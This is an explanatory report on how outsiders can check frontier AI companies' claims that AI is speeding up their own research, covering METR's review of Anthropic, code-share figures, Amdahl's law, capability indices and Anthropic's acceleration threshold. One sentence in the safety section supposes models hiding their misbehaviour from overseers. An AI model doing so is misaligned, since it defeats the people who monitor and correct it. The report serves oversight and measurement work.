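# Independent verification of AI companies' claims about the speed of their research

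## The speed claims AI companies make, and why outsiders struggle to check them

During 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, announced that their own AI systems were speeding up AI R&D, the work of designing, training and improving AI models. People outside these companies struggle to verify such claims independently because most of the evidence, such as code, experiment logs and test scores of unreleased models, is kept inside the companies. The best-known attempt came in the autumn of 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, spent about 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

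### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer runs vast amounts of text and code through the network and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of what comes next. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In the next phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program. An automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both phases run on thousands of specialised chips. The industry calls this calculating capacity compute, and developers always want more of it than they have.

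Most research goes into deciding what to change in those two phases. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a different mix of data, tries it on a small model, and uses it in the big training run if it works. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then integrate the successful ideas into a core run. A failure at any of these steps, or a shortage of compute, can delay the whole process.

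AI tools are now used in nearly every step of AI research, though very unevenly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay, divides the work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). Anthropic says Claude can find its own method for a loosely described engineering problem and can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person or better, but is still much weaker at choosing goals. OpenAI's data look similar. The company sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work, and research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026. By August, technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

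Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), in some cases beating human experts. They found little data on whether AI helps much with monitoring large training runs.

### What the companies have claimed

Anthropic and OpenAI each attached a headline claim to the publications above. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), also made one for his company in *Cloud Next ‘26*.

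| Company | Date | Claim | Definition | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 22 April 2026 | AI generates 75% of new code | All new code at Google that AI generates and engineers approve; no counting method given | Google, according to Pichai |
| Anthropic | June 2026, for May 2026 | Claude writes more than 80% of merged code | Share of the lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Anthropic |
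| OpenAI | 6 September 2026 | OpenAI has an "automated research intern" | A system that completes clearly specified research jobs while people direct it, some of them jobs that would occupy an experienced researcher for several days | OpenAI |

Each company chose what to count and did the counting itself, so it makes little sense to rank Anthropic ahead of Google because 80% is more than 75%. Google's figure covers the whole company, including a lot of software unrelated to training models. Anthropic's figure covers code that engineers have merged into the shared codebase, and it depends on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Some of the lines that Anthropic does not credit to Claude were generated by other software rather than written by hand.

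Several figures from one company are somewhat more useful than a single figure, if the company used the same counting method each time. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives the earlier AI-generated share of Google's new code as 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. Google CEO Sundar Pichai wrote that agents and engineers together had finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year before. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) called time claims like this "pretty impossible to fact-check".

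OpenAI's claim is different in kind. The company set itself a goal in the autumn of 2025 and later declared that it had reached it "according to our measurements". It published a good deal of supporting material with the claim, including a methods appendix in which it uses "researcher" to mean any member of the research organisation, including people who manage projects. OpenAI also disclosed that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Whether the word "intern" is fair depends on how much help one expects an intern to need, and no outsider took part in deciding that.

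None of the three figures measures the speed of research. A company could have AI write all of its code and still release better models no sooner than before, if writing code was never the bottleneck. OpenAI concedes something similar when it writes that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of agent use.

### Why the pace matters for safety

Suppose a team needs six months to build and test a safeguard against a dangerous ability, such as helping with cyberattacks. If the pace of AI progress doubles, models will gain as much ability in those six months as they previously gained in a year, and the team may have tested its safeguard on a model that is already well out of date. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, similarly argues that faster progress leaves less time to prepare countermeasures in fields where attack is easier than defence, such as engineered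 viruses.

OpenAI argues that AI will speed up safety work too. Chan and colleagues take this seriously, since automation could give people more time for oversight and produce better tools for it. But they worry that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour. Laws and institutions also adapt at their own speed. Chan and colleagues found little data on which effect is stronger. Anthropic does report one early sign of strain on oversight, which is that its engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

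Research speed also appears in the rules that companies set for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic seemed to her to have crossed this threshold already. If a threshold depends on a measurement, the people who make that measurement have a lot of influence over whether it applies.

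It is not obvious whether a company would be tempted to overstate or understate its number. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, and fast progress appeals to investors. But fast progress also brings safety obligations nearer and strengthens the case of people who want regulation, some of whom work at the companies. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company published its claims. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. IFP examined the letter and found that it gave no specific justification for its main claims. IFP concluded that evaluating those claims properly takes more than open letters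 and private company studies.

### Why public data fall short

Outsiders can't reliably judge the speed of a company's research by how quickly its released models improve, because companies use their newest models internally before they sell them, if they sell them at all. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November.

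Leaving out unreleased models changes the estimate. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times in a system card, the technical document that comes with a new model. METR's later estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). IFP describes an earlier disagreement of the same sort. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had begun a new, steeper trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. This disagreement was hard to interpret from public scores alone.

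Public benchmarks are also limited because they mostly test software engineering and barely test the choice of research ideas. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) pointed out that most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use coding agents, where much of the recent progress has happened.

The records that could show whether the speed claims are true are trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the company's cuts to METR's report in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument suits Anthropic, but it could still be right. Chan and colleagues,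 none of whom wrote on behalf of an AI company, also think that developers may need to share some measures only with auditors or key government officials.

Companies can keep even fairly modest details secret. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement to one of its Risk Reports, the periodic documents in which it makes its case for how risky its models are. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the supplement contained results from internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the list of questions from a staff survey. Readers can learn little from the survey answers without knowing the questions.

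### What it means to check a claim

People use the word "verify" for several quite different activities, and it helps to keep them apart.

Outsiders can check a claim's arithmetic using only the published text. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that after it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, and the rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures are consistent only if the other models had been getting nearly three times as much computing as Astra-class experiments beforehand (0.85 × 59.2 ÷ 17.2 ≈ 2.9). This calculation can't confirm that they had, because arithmetic can expose contradictions but can't show that consistent numbers are true.

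Reproducing a result means rerunning the test to see whether it gives the same answer. This works well when the model is publicly sold and the test is available. But nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its count of merged code, because that would require the codebase and the system that attributes each line.

Readers who can't see the evidence behind a claim have to trust someone who has. It helps to know how much that person saw, who pays them, and whether they were free to publish what they found. The public is in this position with METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

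In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Archie Chaudhury assessed whether outsiders could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. He scored the claims on six criteria he designed himself. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the developer's test setting.

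Chaudhury presents this small, single-author audit as a proof of concept, and a different choice of claims or criteria could easily change the percentage. An unverifiable claim may also be true. The audit examined documents about the performance, safety and reliability of models. Claims about research speed would probably be verifiable less often, because outsiders normally lack the access needed to check them.

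A comparison by Epoch AI is more reassuring. Epoch took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's reported score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, with the score from its own runs. The widest gap, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was 2.8 percentage points. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. No difference was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

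However, a developer could have added three points to its result without being caught, because Epoch's own scores have a standard error of two to three points. The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, and all the models were released between 2023 and 2025. Mistral had not reported a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's.

The two findings are compatible. Epoch checked the sort of claim that is easiest to reproduce, a score on a known test by a model that outsiders can run, and found the developers' reports reliable. The developers also knew that anybody could repeat the test. Their accuracy is some evidence of good faith in general, but it is little evidence of how carefully they count things that nobody else can count.

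### METR and its funding

Most of what outsiders know about research speed at Anthropic comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its stated purpose is to find out whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR began by measuring what agents can do on a computer and has since moved into investigating incidents and reviewing companies' risk reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on pilot risk assessments.

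METR is funded mostly by donations from individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them for research, engineering, and evaluations.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". One of her examples was that METR was then willing to accept limited donations from individual employees of AI companies. It now refuses money from employees of frontier developers, but it still needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them if it hopes to be invited back. There is at least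 one sign that this has not made METR timid. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research. METR published the review in May, three months before Anthropic let its researchers in again for the longer assessment.

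## What "research speed" means, and how much of it is due to AI

People use "research speed" to mean several different quantities, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier concerns only one of them. Companies often switch between these quantities in a single sentence. Anthropic, for instance, writes that it hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems, "which is speeding up our work". The share of the work done by AI and the speed of the work are separate quantities, and either can change while the other stays the same.

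### Five quantities that people confuse

The simplest measure is the speed-up on one task, which is the time the task takes a person without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a researcher needs two hours to fix a bug and an AI agent lets her fix it in ten minutes, the speed-up is 12x. She may still get little more done in a week, because she meets such a bug only once a month or because she spends the saved time waiting for a training run to finish.

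Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it, over all of their work. Its size depends on whether "more" means faster or more valuable. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed change of 3x, but a median change of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of the work. METR expects speed to overstate value in general. A likely reason is that people use AI for extra jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Uplift can also rise without AI doing a larger share of the work. For example, a new model might write the same parts of the code as the old one but get them right the first time, so the researcher no longer has to spend time correcting them.

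Anthropic's figure of 80% of merged code measures the share of work that AI does. This share can rise while the pace of progress stays the same, for example if a company replaces half of its engineers with agents that do the same work at the same speed. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking the extent of automation separately from its effects on progress. To measure the extent, they would look at how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than to people.

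The pace of capability progress is how fast a developer's best models improve on a fixed scale, such as points a year on a capability index (a single score that combines many benchmarks). It can rise for reasons that have little to do with AI help. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd looked at Anthropic's Mythos model, which appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own index. AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. But the result might also have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind, or it might have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much. Todd found luck and extra compute more plausible than AI-assisted research.

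AI-attributable acceleration is the part of an acceleration that would disappear if researchers had no AI help. It can rise while the measured pace stays flat. For example, a chip shortage might have halved a developer's pace if AI help had not exactly made up the loss. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, but a graph of the developer's models would show nothing unusual.

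### From a faster task to a faster researcher

Computer engineers have a formula, Amdahl's law, for how much faster a whole job goes when only part of it speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that the improvement affects, and s is the speed-up on that share. If a researcher with a 40-hour week becomes 12 times faster at half of her work (s = 12, p = 0.5), those 20 hours shrink to 1 hour 40 minutes, but the other 20 hours remain. She finishes the week's work in 21 hours 40 minutes, an uplift of about 1.85x. If AI speeds up 80% of her work by the same factor, she finishes in 10 hours 40 minutes, an uplift of 3.75x. Even an infinitely fast AI could not take her beyond 2x at p = 0.5, or beyond 5x at p = 0.8. To become 12 times faster overall, she would need AI to take over at least 92% of her original work.

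It is easy to get p wrong because it refers to the working week before AI arrived. At p = 0.8, the researcher now spends a quarter of her shorter week on the work that AI speeds up. Someone who asked her today how she divides her time and put 0.25 into the formula would get an uplift of 1.3x instead of 3.75x.

The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, although people tend to do more of whatever has become faster. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied this to Anthropic's report that its contributors' daily output of merged code had reached eight times the 2021–2024 level by the second quarter of 2026. Suppose coding had taken half of their time, and every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding could only have doubled the output of both, so code output could not have risen eightfold. Researchers must therefore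 have moved towards projects that use a lot of code. Kwa concluded that, under every model he tried, coding agents alone had given Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2x.

Kwa's calculation depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. One reader replied to Kwa that their team could now test more product ideas at a lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. If AI research works like that, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail, and the uplift is smaller than Kwa's models imply.

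### From a faster researcher to faster research

Even a true uplift of 12x would not make research 12 times faster, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Economists often describe this sort of process as a product in which each input has an exponent:

research output = labour^0.3 × compute^0.7

The exponent of 0.3 is only an illustration, but it has some basis. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of that budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

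With this exponent, twelve times the labour and the same compute give 12^0.3, or about 2.1 times the research output. The 3.75x uplift from the earlier example gives about 1.5 times the output. To double its output through labour alone, a company would need ten times as much labour. Tripling its compute with no change in labour would give nearly 2.2 times the output.

Todd's estimates for Anthropic fit this pattern. Anthropic's researchers reported an average uplift of about 4x from Mythos. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the true gain in labour productivity was nearer 1.6x, which Todd estimates would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a true 4x gain would less than double the pace of progress, which implies a labour exponent below 0.5 in the formula above.

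The product form may still be too optimistic, because in it more labour can always make up for some of the missing compute. This is partly true, because better-chosen experiments save compute. But if every idea needed a fixed amount of compute to test, a laboratory with twelve times the researchers and the same chips would produce no more than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into experiments, and only about 10% into final training runs.

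In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute teams receive, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

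### Diminishing returns and feedback

Research also tends to get harder as a field advances, because people find the easy improvements first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI looks similar so far. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach the same ability. They assume that research effort also grew about threefold a year. Steady progress therefore depended on rapidly growing inputs, so a one-off jump in productivity, however large, speeds up progress only for a while. For the acceleration to continue, each better model has to make research more productive again.

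People often call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), point out that the term has very different definitions. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, and others only for full automation or faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens in their model when

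return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and effort grew at about the same rate. They set the capability gained from efficiency at 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and Epoch's capability index, the ECI. At that value, 1% more algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 index points. They have almost no evidence for the middle number, the effect of capability on research productivity, so they calculate how large it would have to be for each ECI point to bring enough additional research to gain another. The result is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point would need to make research about 15% more productive.

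Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI gave engineers any uplift. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x uplift. If uplift grew by the same percentage with each of the 16 points, each point added 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%.

There are good reasons to think this is too high. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the staff overestimated their uplift, and point out that labour is only one input to research. With the illustrative exponent of 0.3, the same 4x would amount to only about 2.6% a point. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If uplift doubled over the last four, research productivity, as this calculation defines it, would have risen by about 19%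 a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing. The two authors who wrote for METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose AI is excellent at improving kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI could at most double it, and the developer would then have to look for improvements elsewhere. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to the common observation that AI is only taking the low-hanging fruit by comparing an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot would bring in a very large harvest at first, even if it never learned to reach the higher branches.

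### How much credit AI should get

To work out how much of an acceleration is due to AI, an assessor has to estimate how fast the same company's research would have gone in the same months without AI help. The estimate should assume the compute, staff and data that the company actually had. Using last year's inputs would be wrong, because inputs normally grow and the old pace depended on that growth.

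It is not always clear what counts as AI help. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. If Anthropic sells access to Claude and buys chips with the money, the extra research done with those chips is in some sense due to Claude. But Anthropic would still have the chips if its researchers stopped using AI tools. An assessor who asks only how much AI helps with research should therefore exclude the chips' contribution.

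A further difficulty is that the effects of different causes multiply. In the labour and compute formula, suppose AI makes labour twelve times as productive while the company triples its compute. If research output starts at 1, it rises to about 4.5, an increase of 3.5. AI alone would have added 1.1 and compute alone about 1.2. The remaining 1.3 or so comes from the two changes combined, so there is no obvious way to attribute it to either.

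A statement that AI caused a certain share of a speedup can have more than one meaning. Suppose a company's research pace has doubled and an assessor attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the split is additive, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8x. If the split is multiplicative, the doubling is the product of two factors, and AI accounts for 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. AI's factor is then 2^0.8, or about 1.74x, and the factor for everything else is 2^0.2, or about 1.15x.

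The additive split has an awkward feature. If AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2x, and the real pace is only 1.67 times that. So the answer depends on whether one adds AI to the old situation or removes it from the new one. The multiplicative split gives 1.74x both ways. These differences are fairly small for a doubling but become very large for faster progress:

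| Meaning of "80% due to AI" | Pace has doubled | Pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Additive split, adding AI to the old pace | 1.8x | 8.2x |
| Multiplicative split | 1.74x | 6.3x |
| Additive split, removing AI from the new pace | 1.67x | 3.6x |

### What counts as crossing a threshold

These choices matter in practice because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to the pace of progress. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the threshold for automated R&D is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration".

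Anthropic sets three conditions for dramatic acceleration. First, it must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" that it has seen without significant AI contributions to the research. Second, there must be a plausible case that the faster pace is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, and not just to more staff, more compute or general productivity. Third, it must seem likely that the acceleration would increase further if the trend continued.

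Doubling the rate of progress is demanding because it squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute grows 3x and algorithmic efficiency improves 3x, for a combined 9x. At double that rate, the combined gain is 9 × 9, or 81x. If compute still grows by only 3x, algorithms have to improve by 27x, which is three times their former pace on a logarithmic scale. With a labour exponent of 0.3, a developer would need about 39 times as much labour to triple its research output through labour alone. Anthropic can therefore truthfully report large productivity gains while still saying that it is below the threshold.

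Anthropic has had trouble settling the definition. Its February 2026 version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace would not cross the threshold, even if the pace would have been dramatically lower without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. This is sensible, but if AI were making up for a temporary chip shortage, the pace could jump as soon as the shortage ended, and the threshold would have given no warning.

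The choice of baseline can decide the result. If a developer's models improved by 8 index points a year until early 2024, by 15 points a year over the next two years, and by 24 points a year now, its pace has tripled since the first period but is only 1.6 times that of the second. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest period that covers at least three model generations and in which AI did not yet contribute significantly. Someone therefore has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. If they choose early 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, much of the second period is excluded and the threshold becomes easier to cross.

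Whether a developer has crossed the threshold can also depend on the attribution rule. In the earlier example, where the pace doubled and AI gets 80% of the credit, the developer probably meets Anthropic's condition, because 80% is a substantial part of the doubling. It would fail a stricter rule under which AI alone must have doubled the pace, since AI's own contribution is at most 1.8x. Anthropic's definition gives no percentage for "substantially". In one place it requires reasons that "likely" relate to automation, and in another only a "plausible" connection. People who agree on all the measurements could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

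A threshold with a larger number is not necessarily harder to reach. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, 8 experts and 10 people with outstanding forecasting records estimated the chance of a "3X acceleration". METR defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both spending on chips and better algorithms. The gap in effective compute between two models is how much more compute developers would have needed to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them.

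METR's baseline was thus a fixed period that ended before the faster progress of 2024 and 2025. If the pace in those two years was already twice the 2018–2024 average, with no significant help from AI, a developer would need only another 1.5x to reach METR's "3X", but 2x to reach Anthropic's doubling. METR's definition also doesn't require the speedup to come from AI, so a company could meet it by buying enough chips, although the forecasters thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

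The experts gave the 3X acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the other forecasters gave it 8%. They may not all have been forecasting the same event. METR's introduction described a 3X acceleration as making as much progress every year as in the previous three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, but the formal question used an earlier baseline. METR also saw signs in the participants' written explanations that they had interpreted the concepts differently.

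## Measuring speed from the capabilities of successive models

Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling in the rate of progress, and calculating that rate requires scoring new and old models on the same scale. A single benchmark doesn't last long enough, because Epoch AI finds that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, after which a better model can't score noticeably higher. Researchers mostly use two scales that last longer. A capability index combines many benchmarks, and the time horizon measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take people.

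### How a capability index works

Epoch's index, the ECI, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

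The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, provided other results link them. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and an old model with a capability of 130 scores 50% on the easy one. The easy benchmark's difficulty must then be 130. The old model scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts its difficulty at 140. A new model that was never run on the easy benchmark scores 73% on the hard one, so its capability must be about 150.

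A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for values that fit the whole table of scores. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since a score near 0% or 100% provides little information. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing budgets, so it doesn't depend on progress being smooth. It also produces a 90% interval for each score.

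Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these numbers are arbitrary, a pace of 15 points a year is informative only as a ratio to another pace. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a model's score can shift when new results come in, even if nobody has tested that model again. An analyst should therefore take all scores from the same edition of the index.

The ratio still depends on an assumption about the scale. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the ECI. But a different formula could put the models in the same order while stretching the upper end of the scale, and steady progress would then look like an acceleration. Benchmark scores can show fairly clearly that one model is better than another, but they are weaker evidence that the latest improvement was twice as large as the one before.

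Outsiders can at least repeat Epoch's calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks and its code is public. The index is based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which lists detecting sudden accelerations, including those that might come from automated AI research, among the method's uses. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and members of its safety team helped write it, but Epoch has full rights over the index.

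### How Anthropic's index differs

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses the same basic method with much more private data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an index of about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic combined its results with Epoch's public data, but few results link the two sets, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

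Anthropic has not said publicly exactly what the internal benchmarks test. Todd reports a best guess that the AECI contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's ECI. If so, the AECI may be more relevant to AI research. It would also rise faster than the ECI whenever Anthropic concentrated on coding.

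Anthropic published the scores only as a plot, so abstatisticalconsulting had to extract the values from the image for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Todd heard that Anthropic had made a scaling error by setting the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 instead of the original June version, which made its scores for later models too high. If Anthropic corrected this by shrinking the whole scale, the acceleration factor would not change, because it is the ratio of two slopes and both would shrink by the same proportion.

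### Reading an acceleration factor off the scores

To calculate an acceleration factor, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and chooses a break date. The analyst fits one straight line to the models before the break and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. If a developer's scores rose 15 points a year before the break and 28.5 points a year after it, the factor is 28.5 ÷ 15, or 1.9x.

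Errors in the scores matter much more over short periods. A standard error of 1.5 points per score is realistic, since Epoch's 90% intervals imply about 1.3 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and nearly 2 for Claude Fable 5. If the first and last scores of a period each have that error, and the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. The measured speed is then uncertain by about 2 points a year over a one-year period, but by about 8.5 points a year over three months, because converting the three-month difference to an annual rate multiplies its error by four.

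If the baseline were exactly 15, a pace of 28.5 measured over a full year would give a factor between roughly 1.8x and 2.0x. The same pace measured over three months would give a factor between 1.3x and 2.5x. These ranges cover only one standard error on either side, so the true value would lie outside them about a third of the time. The baseline is also uncertain, which widens the ranges further.

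More models between the first and last help average out the errors, but only if the errors are independent. If Anthropic's newest models all do unusually well on the same few benchmarks, adding another new model won't correct the error they share.

### Choices that change the answer

Epoch AI's public scores for Claude models show how much the result depends on the analyst. The table below uses only released models that set a record for Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Its factors are rough calculations from the scores Epoch published in September 2026.

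| Method | Points a year before the break | Points a year after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break at Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), joining the first and last model of each period | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7x |
| Same break, with a line fitted to the seven models up to it and another to the five after it | 13.2 | 18.5 | 1.4x |
| Same fitted lines, leaving out Claude Fable 5 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 1.1x |
| Break at Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), joining the first and last model of each period | 15.5 | 16.1 | 1.0x |

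Whether the measurements show a substantial acceleration or almost none depends mostly on one model, Claude Fable 5. The result also depends heavily on the date chosen to separate the earlier period from the later one, because Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly between February and September 2025, by about 8.6 points a year. Counting those months in the earlier period lowers the baseline and makes the later pace look faster by comparison, while counting them in the later period makes the acceleration almost disappear.

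These figures don't refute METR's estimate of 1.9x for Anthropic, which came from a different index and included unreleased models. Epoch's table also has no score for Mythos Preview. The 1.7x in the first row doesn't confirm the estimate either, because it changes so easily.

An analyst who chooses the break date after looking at the scores can easily find an acceleration that isn't there. Even if progress is steady, random errors will make the later slope steeper at some possible break dates, so someone who tries ten dates and reports the one with the largest increase will usually find a speed-up. The best protection is to fix the date in advance, or to check whether the new trend predicts the scores of models that come out later. In an early test of the second kind, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of eight earlier models, and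 Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, only one point above it. Because Opus 4.7 was a less capable model, its score neither supported nor disproved an acceleration.

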